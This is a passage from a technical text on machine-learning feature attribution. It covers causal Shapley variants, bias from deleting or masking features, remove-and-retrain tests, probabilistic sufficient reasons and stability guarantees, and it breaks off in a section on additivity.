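glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

Diabetes is 1 for the 15% of patients who have it and 0 for the others. The carbohydrate in the breakfast averages 60 grams, with a standard deviation of 25, and is unrelated to diabetes. The noise has a standard deviation of 10.

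In causal language, glucose is a collider, which means that two separate causes, here breakfast and diabetes, affect it. Once the reading is known, the two causes become related, because a large breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. For a reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 87% after a breakfast with 40 grams of carbohydrate, 21% after 60 grams, and 1% after 80 grams.

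Ordinary Shapley values include this effect. Let v be the probability of diabetes given the known features, and take the patient with a reading of 130 and 80 grams of carbohydrate:

- knowing neither feature: 15%
- knowing only the carbohydrates: 15%
- knowing only the glucose: 17.7%
- knowing both: 1.1%

The carbohydrates contribute 0 if they come first and −16.7 percentage points if they come second, so their score is about −8.3. A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

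The letters cc stand for "causal context". When Martin and Haufe measure what a feature adds to a set of other features, they don't treat the others as observed. They ask what would happen if someone had set those features to their values:

contribution of i to S = average of y given i, with S set − average of y, with S set

If someone overwrote every patient's glucose reading with 130, the reading would carry no information about breakfast or diabetes. Breakfast and diabetes would still be unrelated, so the carbohydrates would contribute nothing to the prediction. If someone instead overwrote every patient's recorded breakfast with 80 grams of carbohydrates, the glucose reading would be as informative as before.

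| Score, in percentage points | Glucose | Carbohydrates | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | −5.6 | −8.3 | −13.9 |
| cc-Shapley value | −5.6 | 0 | −5.6 |

As Martin and Haufe say, the information from the suppressor now counts towards the glucose. But half of the glucose's ordinary Shapley score already came from interpreting the glucose in light of the breakfast, so its score stays the same and the carbohydrates' share disappears. The scores no longer sum to the 13.9-point fall in the probability, so the method lacks completeness. It also lacks symmetry, because it observes the feature it is scoring but sets the others.

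A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets an importance score of zero if the graph implies that the feature is unrelated to the target. Setting a feature's value removes the arrows that point into it, so it can't create the kind of relation between causes that observing their shared effect (a collider) creates.

They also simulated 3,000 linear causal models with eight features each, and measured how one feature's relation to the target changed when they accounted for a second feature. Where the second feature was mainly a collider, observing its value usually changed the relation a lot, while setting its value did not change it. In a more complex simulation of diabetes, a high body mass index raised the risk, but ordinary Shapley values suggested the opposite. The cc-Shapley values had the expected direction. On real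 measurements of eight proteins, the cc-Shapley values were also closer than the ordinary ones to each protein's separate relation to the target, though nobody knows the correct scores for the protein data.

Another causal version of the Shapley value, do-Shapley, measures only what a feature causes. It gives zero to both glucose and carbohydrates because neither causes diabetes in this example. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead uses the model's prediction, which all its inputs affect. Martin and Haufe found that this method again gave large breakfasts a negative score.

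The main drawback of cc-Shapley is that the user must know the causal graph, or be able to infer it from the data, and must assume that no unmeasured factor affects several of the variables. In medicine or economics, experts may disagree about both the graph and the assumption. The method also needs two predictive models for every feature and every set of other features, which is impractical for large inputs. In this form, it doesn't suit images, because the same pixel may show a tumour in one scan and healthy tissue in the next.

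Even with the correct graph, the scores describe the best possible prediction of the outcome, not a particular trained model. If a hospital's model corrects glucose readings for the carbohydrates a patient ate at breakfast, the carbohydrates still get a cc-Shapley value of zero, even though recording the wrong amount could change the model's diagnosis.

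## Does deleting a feature measure the effect of its absence?

Most models need a complete input, so a researcher who deletes part of a photograph has to put something else in its place. The output may then change because of what she put there.

### One change with two causes

Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a 90% probability of showing a dog. A researcher covers the dog's ears with a black square, and the probability falls to 30%. This happens in three steps:

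1. The network receives as many pixels as before. Those in the square are black, which is a colour like any other and not a sign for "unknown".
2. Few of the training photographs contained a black square, so training did little to make the network's output sensible for one.
3. The network processes the square together with the rest of the picture. Its output therefore depends both on the missing ears and on the square.

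In principle, we can separate the two effects by averaging the output over realistic photographs that match the uncovered part, as conditional sampling does. If that average is 80%, the fall of 60 points splits as follows:

lost information: 90 − 80 = 10 points

reaction to the square: 80 − 30 = 50 points

A removal score measures the combined effect of losing the feature's information and adding the square that covers it. These two effects can work in opposite directions, so a small score can hide a real loss of information.

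Placeholders for words cause the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To delete the only word, a researcher replaces it with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a hidden word. This symbol never appeared in the model's training on the task, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. Suppose two training runs both give "good" a 95% probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 90% and the other 10%. The word's importance, measured as the drop in probability when it is masked, is then 5 points in the first run and 85 in the second.

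Independent sampling creates strange inputs too, for example when a random word replaces "bank" in "the river bank".

### Removing pixels and training again

A common way to test an attribution method is to remove the highest-scoring features and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) objected that accuracy may fall only because the altered images are unfamiliar to the model. In their alternative, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), a researcher scores the pixels of every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of them, highest scores first, with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the scores identify important pixels, this network should be less accurate than one trained after the same share of pixels is replaced at random.

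They first replaced pixels at random in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With 90% of the pixels replaced, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.53%. More than four fifths of the fall therefore came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images rather than from lost information.

Hooker and colleagues then tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient. On all three image datasets, removing the pixels that these methods ranked highest lowered the retrained networks' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Without retraining, the same methods had appeared to work. SmoothGrad did not beat random removal either, but two of its variants easily did. One squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and the other takes their variance.

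To defend retraining, Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label. They tested the worst possible ranking, which puts the 12 uninformative features at the top. Removing those 12 quickly lowered the accuracy of a trained linear model, whereas a retrained model lost no accuracy until informative features were removed. They concluded that the test without retraining gave a wrong ranking a good score.

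The formula for the dataset suggests another reading. All 16 features share a strong source of noise, so the 12 are suppressor variables, like the weight of the empty bowl in the previous section. The trained model uses them to cancel the noise, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise using only the four informative features. On this reading, both tests are valid, but the test without retraining measures what the trained model uses, while ROAR measures what a new model needs.

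Like removal scores, ROAR can also miss the importance of duplicated features. The shape of the removed area can carry information too. If a method picks out exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole that a new network can learn to recognize. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further, persistent bias related to how blurred the score maps are.

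### Black squares and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied what image classifiers predict when parts of a photograph are missing. They compared two kinds of network on ImageNet. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, needs a complete grid of pixels, so they blacked out squares of 16 × 16 pixels. ViT-S, a vision transformer, processes an image as a set of patches labelled with their positions, so they could leave patches out without replacing them.

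When half of each image was blacked out at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Black squares make a photograph look a little like a crossword. With only a quarter of the image black, most of the network's predictions already had little to do with the original one. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first, so the loss of important content was probably not the main cause. The transformer usually kept its original prediction or moved to a related class.

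Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias, and it affects any attribution method that works by removing features. They computed LIME explanations using eight different colours to replace the removed features. For ResNet-50, two explanations of the same prediction that used different colours agreed hardly more than two random explanations.

They also removed the highest-scoring regions to see how soon the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, it changed at almost the same point whether the scores came from the network's own explanation, another network's explanation or a random number generator. For the transformer, its own explanations changed the prediction soonest, as they should. Training ResNet-50 on images with half of their squares blacked out largely fixed the problem.

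### Masked words

Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words from the input of BERT and RoBERTa, language models they had trained to classify text. They hid 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy, assuming that stranger inputs would cause more errors. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or an attention mask, which prevents the model from using the hidden words. Replacing words with a vector of zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token.

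Averaging over replacements sampled from a language model is the closest of the five methods to conditional sampling, but it often did more than 10 points worse than the best method. With a perfect sampler and a perfect classifier, this average would give the best possible prediction from the remaining words. The poor result is therefore evidence of flaws in these particular models rather than in the idea.

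Hase and colleagues then trained BERT on both masked and complete texts. Accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal methods almost disappeared. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets.

The change also affected a standard measure of explanations, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the most important words are removed. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, removing the words found by a random search lowered the confidence of ordinary models by 55.8 points, but lowered the confidence of models trained on masked texts by only 31.6. Some of this difference could be because the two sets of models rely on different words.

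Hase and colleagues reject the usual objection that deletion confuses lost information with unfamiliarity. They argue that when a single trained model's output changes, the cause is clearly the replacement of the features. Asking what the output would have been if the masked input were familiar means asking about a different model with different training. They object instead that readers expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data. A score that depends on the random starting weights does not meet that expectation, even if it correctly describes the model's response to the mask token.

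### Predictions from almost nothing

Deletion can also leave a prediction unchanged when it should change. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) used a method they call input reduction, which repeatedly removes the least important word from an input for as long as the model's prediction stays the same. One model was given a passage about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" Input reduction shortened the question to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

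On average, questions about passages and questions about images both shrank to 2.3 words, and in a test of logical relations between two sentences, the second sentence shrank to 1.5. When people were given the reduced texts, their score on the questions about passages fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on the questions about images fell from 76.1% to 40.6%. In most of the tests, they did not clearly prefer the reduced texts to ones shortened at random.

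Feng and colleagues blame the models' overconfidence, since the models had never been trained to be uncertain about nonsense. As evidence, they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced inputs. After this training, the average reduced question about a passage grew to 5.0 words, people's score on these questions rose to 51.6, and accuracy on normal inputs barely changed. The Tesla question shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52.

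Input reduction tests only one alternative to the original question, the one with every word except "did" removed. It therefore does not show that "did" was a sufficient reason for the original answer, in the sense defined earlier. The question "How much did Astor invest?" also contains "did" but has a different answer.

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found the same effect in images. They masked pixels step by step in images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, until only the 5% that best preserved the network's confidence remained. One type of network classified 94.8% of these masked images correctly, compared with 95.2% of the full ones. Four people got 19.2% of a sample of the masked images right. On ImageNet, 9% of an image was enough on average for another network to reach 90% confidence.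 In a photograph of a pizza, those pixels lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table.

Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, and argue that the remaining pixels are real statistical clues in the dataset. Their main evidence is that new networks trained only on images reduced to 5% of their pixels reached 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 51.3% when the pixels were chosen at random. This argument has a gap because the first network had the whole image when it selected the pixels, so their arrangement may reveal the class it predicted.

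Carter and colleagues also found that a second network of the same type, trained on the same full images, classified only 25.8% of the first network's 5% images correctly. This figure should be much higher if the pixels were clues that any good network learns. But the clues could still be real if each network learns different ones, which is how they interpret the result.

The evidence for shared clues is stronger for text. Feng and colleagues gave the reduced sentences from the test of logical relations to a model with a different design, and it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. Researchers already knew that the wording of the second sentence in that dataset often gives away the label.

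### Do large gradients mark the features a network uses?

Computing a gradient doesn't require deleting a feature, so there is no replacement to choose. But many people assume that the features with the largest gradients matter most to the prediction. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* using a version of ROAR. They trained one new network on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients and another on images that kept only those with the smallest, then compared the two networks' accuracy.

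For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest whenever the images kept less than 40% of their pixels. The opposite was true for networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. A simpler ordinary network also passed the test on photographs of house numbers.

Because retraining has the limits described above, Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew which half mattered. One half contained a handwritten 0 or 1 that determined the class, and the other contained a meaningless pattern. The digit was at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. Ordinary networks classified 99.99% of the images correctly, and blanking out the meaningless half almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients were large in both halves. Shah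 and colleagues call this feature leakage, because the gradients for one image also highlight places where the digit appears in other images. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients were large only there.

A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 or −1, which gives the label, and the other nine are 0. A model can always find the label by adding the first five numbers. The gradient of this sum is 1 in all five places, although only one contains the signal. Shah and colleagues prove that the same can happen in a very wide network with one hidden layer, even if it separates the two classes as widely as possible.

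The gradient is correct in this example, since raising the number in an empty place would raise the sum. It measures how the model would respond to a signal there, but the reader wants to know where the signal is now. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros would attribute the whole sum to the place with the signal.

Shah and colleagues leave open how adversarial training reduces leakage, but their example suggests a reason. In their experiment, an attacker could change each number by up to 0.35, and so could lower the sum of five numbers by 1.75, enough to turn 1 into −0.75. A model can resist this attack by counting only the part of each number that lies outside the range from −0.35 to 0.35. After the attack, the signal still contributes 0.3 and the empty places contribute nothing. Near the original input, this model's gradient is 1 for the signal and 0 everywhere else, as the reader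 expected.

Adversarial training produces a different model, so it does not make an existing model's gradients easier to interpret. Carter and colleagues also found overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network, so the training does not prevent it.

### What each remedy changes

Each remedy for the problem of deletion replaces the original question with a slightly different one:

| Remedy | What it changes | Question that the result answers |
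|---|---|---|
| None: keep the placeholder | Nothing | How does this model respond to this placeholder? |
| Training with masked inputs | The model | How does a model that has learned to handle missing features respond when this one is missing? |
| Conditional sampling | The replacement values | What would the model's average output be if we did not know this feature? |
| Retraining after removal | The model and its data | How well can a new model predict without this feature? |
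| Correcting the outputs | The model's final step | How does the corrected model respond to the placeholder? |

Training with masked inputs suits a developer who has not yet released her model, because she can release the version that she explains. It is less useful to an auditor who has to explain a model that is already deployed. Conditional sampling does not change the model, but it needs a good sampler and can assign importance to features the model does not use. Retraining suits a scientist who wants to know whether a measurement is worth collecting.

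Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, propose correcting the model's outputs because doing so takes little computation. In one of their examples, a transformer that finds tumours in brain scans had its prediction change to "healthy" when they masked irrelevant parts of a scan and left the tumour visible. Their method applies a linear formula to the model's output scores, fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the model's prediction for the complete input.

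They tested the method on medical images, tables of patient data and exam questions. For the exam questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024, and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". They measured missingness bias by how much masking changes the frequency of each predicted class, with 0 meaning no change. Their correction often did better than retraining. Retraining worked very well for the brain scans (a bias of 0.0007) but less well for two sets of exam questions (0.17 and 0.15). Built-in support for missing values made the bias of a tree-based model worse on two of the three tables.

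This measure also counts some reasonable behaviour as bias. Suppose 70% of patients are healthy and a mask hides almost everything in their scans. The best guess is then "healthy" for every patient, so the share of "healthy" predictions rises from 70% to 100%. The measure gives this a bias of 0.36. A low value therefore shows that masking has not changed the mix of predictions, but it doesn't show that the model responds correctly to what is missing.

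Sometimes an input really is missing, as when a person sends a question to a vision-language model, which processes images and text, without attaching a picture. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) describes a test that withholds a whole input from such models. The model answers once with each of two inputs alone and once with both, and the test credits every input whose answer alone matches the joint answer. The test applies the same rule to the model's statements about its reliance on the inputs, so researchers can compare those statements with its behaviour. In one task, only one of the two inputs contains the evidence for the answer, which gives researchers a correct answer to check against.

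This rule distinguishes cases that Shapley values treat alike. Both inputs get credit if either alone is enough for the answer, and neither does if the model needs the two together. But an input can also get credit by chance. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses at random without the picture will match the answer it gives with both inputs half the time.

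## Does revealing more features always make a prediction more secure?

One can start with a few features and reveal the rest, instead of deleting features from a complete input. If those few justify the prediction, people expect that revealing the rest will not change it. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use this as a standard for explanations in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, where adding features to a good explanation should rarely change the prediction.

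A strict sufficient reason is a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, so revealing more features can't make the prediction less secure. But strict reasons can be as large as the whole input, so researchers often settle for a set that makes the prediction highly probable. Revealing another feature can then lower that probability.

### Reasons that hold with some probability

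Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give the definitions. Let x be the input to explain, and let z be a random input from the data that agrees with x on the features in S. Then:

v(S) = probability that f(z) = f(x)

S is a probabilistic sufficient reason at level δ if v(S) is at least δ. It is a probabilistic contrastive reason if the prediction changes with probability at least δ when the features in S vary at random and the others keep their values.

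Suppose a lender's model uses two yes-or-no features. Feature 1 is whether the applicant has missed a payment, and feature 2 is whether they have a guarantor. The model refuses only applicants who have missed a payment and have no guarantor, so its output is 0 at (1, 0) and 1 everywhere else. All four combinations are equally common. We want to explain the decision for an applicant at (1, 1), who has missed a payment but has a guarantor, and gets the loan.

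With nothing fixed, a random applicant gets the loan with probability 3/4. Fixing the missed payment leaves only (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the probability falls to 1/2. Fixing both features raises it to 1. At a level of 0.7, the empty set and the set of both features are therefore sufficient reasons, but the missed payment alone is not.

The fall can be much larger. Suppose a shop's fraud filter rejects an order only if exactly one of its two addresses, billing and delivery, is in Britain. Each address is equally likely to be in any of ten countries, including Britain, independently of the other. An order with two British addresses has an 82% probability of acceptance if neither country is known, 10% if one is known, and 100% if both are.

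Such falls can occur in a model that works correctly. In the loan example, learning about missed payments raises the probability of approval from 3/4 to 1 for people who have none, and lowers it to 1/2 for people who have one. The average of 1 and 1/2 is still 3/4. Likewise, in any model, if one value of a feature makes an output more likely, another value must make it less likely.

### What happens on average

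The expectation does hold on average. Bassan and colleagues define the global value of S as the average of v(S) over all inputs, with each input compared with its own prediction. In the loan example, the values are:

| Applicant | Output | Nothing fixed | Feature 1 fixed | Feature 2 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
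| (1, 1) | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 5/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |

The local values fall for two of the four applicants when the wrong feature comes first, but the averages never fall. Bassan and colleagues prove that the global value function is monotone for both sufficient and contrastive reasons.

Suppose someone knows an applicant's values for the features in S and guesses the output by copying that of a random applicant with the same values. The global value is the probability that the guess is right. If a share p of the matching applicants have output 1, this probability is p² + (1 − p)², which is 5/8 when p is 3/4. Revealing feature 1 splits the applicants into two equal groups, with shares of 1 and 1/2. The probabilities of a correct guess are then 1 and 1/2, which average 3/4. Splitting a group never lowers the average probability, because the average of the squares of several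 numbers is at least the square of the numbers' average.

A value function is supermodular if a feature's marginal contribution never decreases as the set of features grows, and submodular if it never increases. With two features, AND is supermodular because the first feature added contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. OR is submodular because the first contributes 1 and the second contributes 0.

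Bassan and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, the global value function is supermodular for sufficient reasons and submodular for contrastive ones. In the table's averages, which are the sufficient values, each feature adds 1/8 to the empty set but 1/4 to the other feature. The global contrastive value of S is 1 minus the sufficient value of the features outside S. It is 0 for the empty set, 1/4 for either feature alone and 3/8 for both, so each feature adds 1/4 if it comes first and 1/8 if it comes second.

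The local values have neither property in general. For the applicant (0, 1), adding either feature to the empty set raises the value by 1/4, but then adding the other feature changes nothing, so the sufficient value function is not supermodular.

The global result requires the features to be independent. If two columns record the same height in different units, revealing the second after the first adds nothing, so the global sufficient value is not supermodular, although it is still monotone.

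### Searching for a small reason

Monotonicity determines whether a simple search works. Bassan and colleagues consider a greedy algorithm that starts with all the features and keeps removing the one whose loss lowers v(S) least. It stops when every further removal would take v(S) below δ. (The printed pseudocode checks the smallest of the remaining values, but the argument in the paper needs the largest.)

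For the order with two British addresses and a level of 0.8, removing either address lowers the probability from 100% to 10%. The search therefore stops and returns both addresses, although the empty set also qualifies, with a probability of 82%. With global values, the probability is 70% for no address, 82% for one and 100% for two, so the search removes one address and correctly keeps the other.

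If v is monotone and no single feature can be removed from a set, then no smaller subset of it is a reason. The search then computes v at most d(d + 1)/2 times, or 5,050 times for 100 features. Without monotonicity, an algorithm may have to check subsets of every size. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Arenas and others that finding a minimal local reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree with uniformly distributed features. They prove the same for neural networks and tree ensembles when the probabilities come from a fixed dataset. In both settings, the greedy search finds a minimal global reason quickly.

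Finding the smallest reason is harder than finding one that can't be reduced. For this, Bassan and colleagues use a greedy search that starts with the empty set and repeatedly adds the feature that raises v(S) most. Submodularity helps because if five features could together close the remaining gap, at least one of them must close at least a fifth of it by itself. For global contrastive reasons, the search returns a set whose size is at most the smallest possible size multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

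The guarantee for global sufficient reasons is weaker. Under supermodularity, two features can be decisive together even if each is useless alone, as in XOR, so the search may get no signal to add either. For both kinds of local reasons, Bassan and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a size within any fixed factor of the smallest, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

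These results concern the computation needed to find a reason, and a global reason that needs little may still be a poor explanation. If every applicant in the dataset has a different income, income alone counts as a global sufficient reason even if the model ignores it, because it identifies the applicant. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same weakness in conditional sampling.

The results about the smallest reason also assume a fixed dataset with independent features, which is rare. If 20 features vary independently within a dataset, every combination of their values must occur, so the dataset needs at least 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. There may also be a huge number of minimal global reasons. Bassan and colleagues construct models for which this number grows almost as fast as the number of subsets of features, so the features missing from the reason a search returns may be no less important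 than those in it.

A global reason doesn't reassure an individual either. Revealing missed payments makes predictions more secure on average, but that doesn't help the applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor.

### Guaranteeing that a selection stays sufficient

For image classifiers, researchers usually test whether a few features are enough to produce a prediction by setting all the others to zero. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) divided a photograph that a vision transformer labelled "goldfish" into 64 patches. The label stayed the same when they kept only the quarter of patches with the highest SHAP values, but it changed to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, when they restored one more patch.

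Xue and colleagues call a selection of features stable if revealing any combination of the other features leaves the prediction unchanged. Selecting the whole image is always stable, but it doesn't show which parts of the image matter. If 16 of 64 patches are selected, checking every combination of the other 48 would take 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion, runs of the model.

They therefore consider two weaker properties. A selection is incrementally stable with radius r if revealing up to r more features never changes the prediction. It is decrementally stable with radius r if, starting from the full input, hiding up to r of the unselected features never changes the prediction.

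Both properties follow if the model's class probabilities respond slowly to masking. Suppose that hiding or revealing one feature changes each probability by at most λ. This is a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. Each revealed feature can lower the probability of the top class by λ and raise that of the runner-up by λ, so the gap between them closes by at most 2λ. The prediction is therefore safe up to a radius of:

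r = (probability of the top class − probability of the runner-up) / 2λ

The two probabilities come from the masked input for incremental stability and from the full input for decremental stability. If the gap is 0.6 and λ is 1/8, the radius is 2.4, so any two features can be added safely.

Ordinary neural networks rarely have a known λ that is small enough to be useful. Xue and colleagues obtain one by multiplicative smoothing, which runs the original model on many copies of the input and uses the average output as the prediction. The method keeps each feature in a fraction λ of the copies and sets it to zero in the rest. Revealing a feature affects only the copies that keep it, and can change a probability by at most 1 in each of them, so the average changes by at most λ.

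Averaging over every possible mask would again take an impossible number of runs. But the proof requires only that each feature appear in a share λ of the copies; the features need not be included independently of one another. Xue and colleagues therefore design sets of 64 masks that give an exact average, so the guarantee involves no sampling error. Each prediction then takes 64 runs of the original model.

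The guarantee is conservative. The gap between two probabilities is at most 1, so the radius can't exceed 1/(2λ), which is 4 of the 64 patches when λ is 1/8. Xue and colleagues ran automated searches on 250 images for changes that would alter the prediction. The results suggested that predictions often stay the same when as much as half of the input changes, although a failed search doesn't prove that no such change exists.

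The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, not the original. When λ is 0, every copy is blank, so the smoothed model always gives the same answer and any selection is stable. Stability is therefore poor evidence that a selection contains the right features unless the smoothed model is still accurate.

### Measuring how often the prediction survives

Jin and colleagues avoid the need for smoothing by replacing the property described above, which they call hard stability, with a weaker one called soft stability. They measure it with the stability rate at radius r, which is the probability that the prediction stays the same when one reveals a set of up to r further features, chosen uniformly at random from all such sets. A rate of 1 is the same as hard stability.

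Anyone who can run the model can estimate this rate. Draw N random sets, run the model on each, and count the share that keep the prediction. To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now the risk of a bad estimate), it is enough that:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε and δ both at 0.1, as in the experiments, N is 150. Reducing ε to 0.01 raises N to about 15,000. N doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of features, because the quantity to estimate is a single proportion, as in an opinion poll.

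Jin and colleagues also use the method to certify hard stability, with fewer samples. If the prediction stays the same for all of 22 randomly chosen sets of features, then with 90% confidence it changes for at most 10% of all the sets. This guarantee is much weaker than hard stability as Xue and colleagues defined it, which allows no exceptions. Someone who could choose which features to reveal might still find a set that changes the prediction.

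They applied the method to 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets, using a vision transformer, two ResNets and the language model RoBERTa. Each photograph had 196 patches, and each explanation consisted of the top 25% of the features. On the image models, selections from LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates. Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method came next, and all four did better than random selections. For RoBERTa, the differences were small.

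Two similar-looking selections of features can differ greatly in how often the prediction stays the same when more features are revealed. In an example on DebugML, the research group's blog, LIME and SHAP selected overlapping parts of the same photograph. When up to two more patches were revealed, the prediction stayed the same 37% of the time for LIME's selection and 76% of the time for SHAP's.

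The rate at a given radius mostly reflects sets at or near the largest size, because they far outnumber the smaller ones. With 147 unselected patches and a radius of 4, about 97% of the possible sets contain exactly four patches. A high rate at radius 4 is therefore weak evidence of what happens when one reveals a single patch. Jin and colleagues mention the alternative of computing a separate rate for each set size and reporting the lowest.

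A high rate can also be misleading because it compares each new prediction with the one for the masked input, not with the original prediction. If the model mistakes a goldfish for a carton when it sees only the selected patches, and keeps doing so as more patches appear, the rate is high. Researchers should therefore check first that the selected features reproduce the original prediction. A low rate is ambiguous too, because three quarters of each masked photograph is blank, and Jain and colleagues showed that blank squares can change a ResNet's prediction. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on how they mask features and how many they select.

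### What smoothing costs

Smoothing makes predictions more stable but less accurate. An earlier draft of *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* reports the accuracy of two smoothed models, tested on 1,000 photographs and on tweets labelled with one of four emotions. The table adds the largest radius that Xue and colleagues' formula could guarantee at each level of smoothing:

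| Share of features kept (λ) | Largest possible guarantee | Accuracy, vision transformer | Accuracy, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no smoothing) | None | 89.3% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 1 feature | 80.9% | 72.7% |
| 0.25 | 2 features | 66.3% | 39.8% |

RoBERTa loses more than half its accuracy when it is smoothed enough to guarantee that revealing two more words won't change its prediction, and even then the guarantee holds only if the model is completely confident in one emotion. Suitable training may reduce this loss. Xue and colleagues trained a separate version of each model on masked inputs for each value of λ, and found that smoothing reduced the transformers' accuracy much less than ResNet-50's.

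Jin and colleagues find that milder smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, is often enough to raise the stability rate. In tests with random selections from 200 photographs and 200 tweets, the rate rose most for the ResNets, and more for RoBERTa than for the vision transformer.

Their explanation uses the unanimity games from the proof of Shapley's theorem. For a given input, they write the model's output under every possible mask as a weighted sum of these games, one for each set T of features. Smoothing multiplies the coefficient of T by λ to the power |T|, because a copy of the input keeps all the features in T with that probability. When λ is 0.5, the effect of a single feature falls to a half and an interaction among three features falls to an eighth, so smoothing most weakens interactions among many features.

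From this they derive a lower bound on the stability rate, and show that smoothing multiplies the gap between this bound and 1 by λ. If λ is 0.5, for example, a bound of 0.6 for the original model becomes 0.8 for the smoothed model. The actual rates may be higher. But the theorem assumes that both models have the same margin, which is how far the output can move before the prediction changes. Smoothing can reduce the margin too. If it halves both the margin and the effect of every added feature, the prediction is no more secure than before.

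### Models whose output rises with a feature

A designer can also build a model whose output never falls as certain features increase, so that, for example, a higher income never reduces an applicant's chance of a loan. Such a model is often called monotone, but its value function can still fall when more features are revealed.

The lender's model at the start of this section is an example. It is monotone in both features, because removing a missed payment or adding a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal. But for the applicant who has both, holding the missed payment fixed lowered v from 3/4 to 1/2.

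A model that is not monotone can still have a monotone value function. The output of XOR can rise or fall with either feature, depending on the other. But if all four combinations are equally common, the value function v is 1/2 with nothing fixed, 1/2 with either feature fixed and 1 with both fixed, so it is monotone for every input.

A monotone model provides a guarantee about changes to an applicant's circumstances when all of them are known, while a monotone value function provides one about revealing more of her circumstances when they stay the same. With a monotone model, an applicant can therefore be sure that earning more would not hurt her, but declaring her current income could still leave her worse off.

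A monotone model guarantees a kind of stability if every revealed value is at least as favourable as the placeholder it replaces. Suppose a lender's score never falls as any of an applicant's assets increases, and the lender counts undeclared assets as zero. Declaring more assets can then never turn an approval into a refusal, and the lender can guarantee this without smoothing or sampling. The guarantee no longer holds if the form also asks about debts, because declaring a debt replaces a zero with a less favourable value.

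## Do features contribute separately, so that their effects add up?

Completeness fixes only the total of the scores for all the features, not what a smaller set of them contributes. If an applicant's income scores 5 and her savings score 3, the output would not necessarily be 8 lower without them. A list with one score per feature can still lead readers to add the scores. In the credit interviews, all nine participants added changes in this way when they read the curves.

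### How to measure additivity

A value function is additive if each feature makes the same marginal contribution to every set. It then has the form:

v(S) = c + sum of w(i) over the features i in S

Here c is the value with no features, and w(i) is the fixed contribution of feature i. To test how close a model comes to this, evaluate v for every way of masking the input and find the c and w(i) that give the smallest squared errors. The share of the variance that this fit explains is:

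R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences between v and its average)

R² is 1 if the effects add up exactly, and 0 if the best additive fit is no better than always predicting the average.

| Features present | AND | Best additive fit | XOR | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
| One | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Both | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

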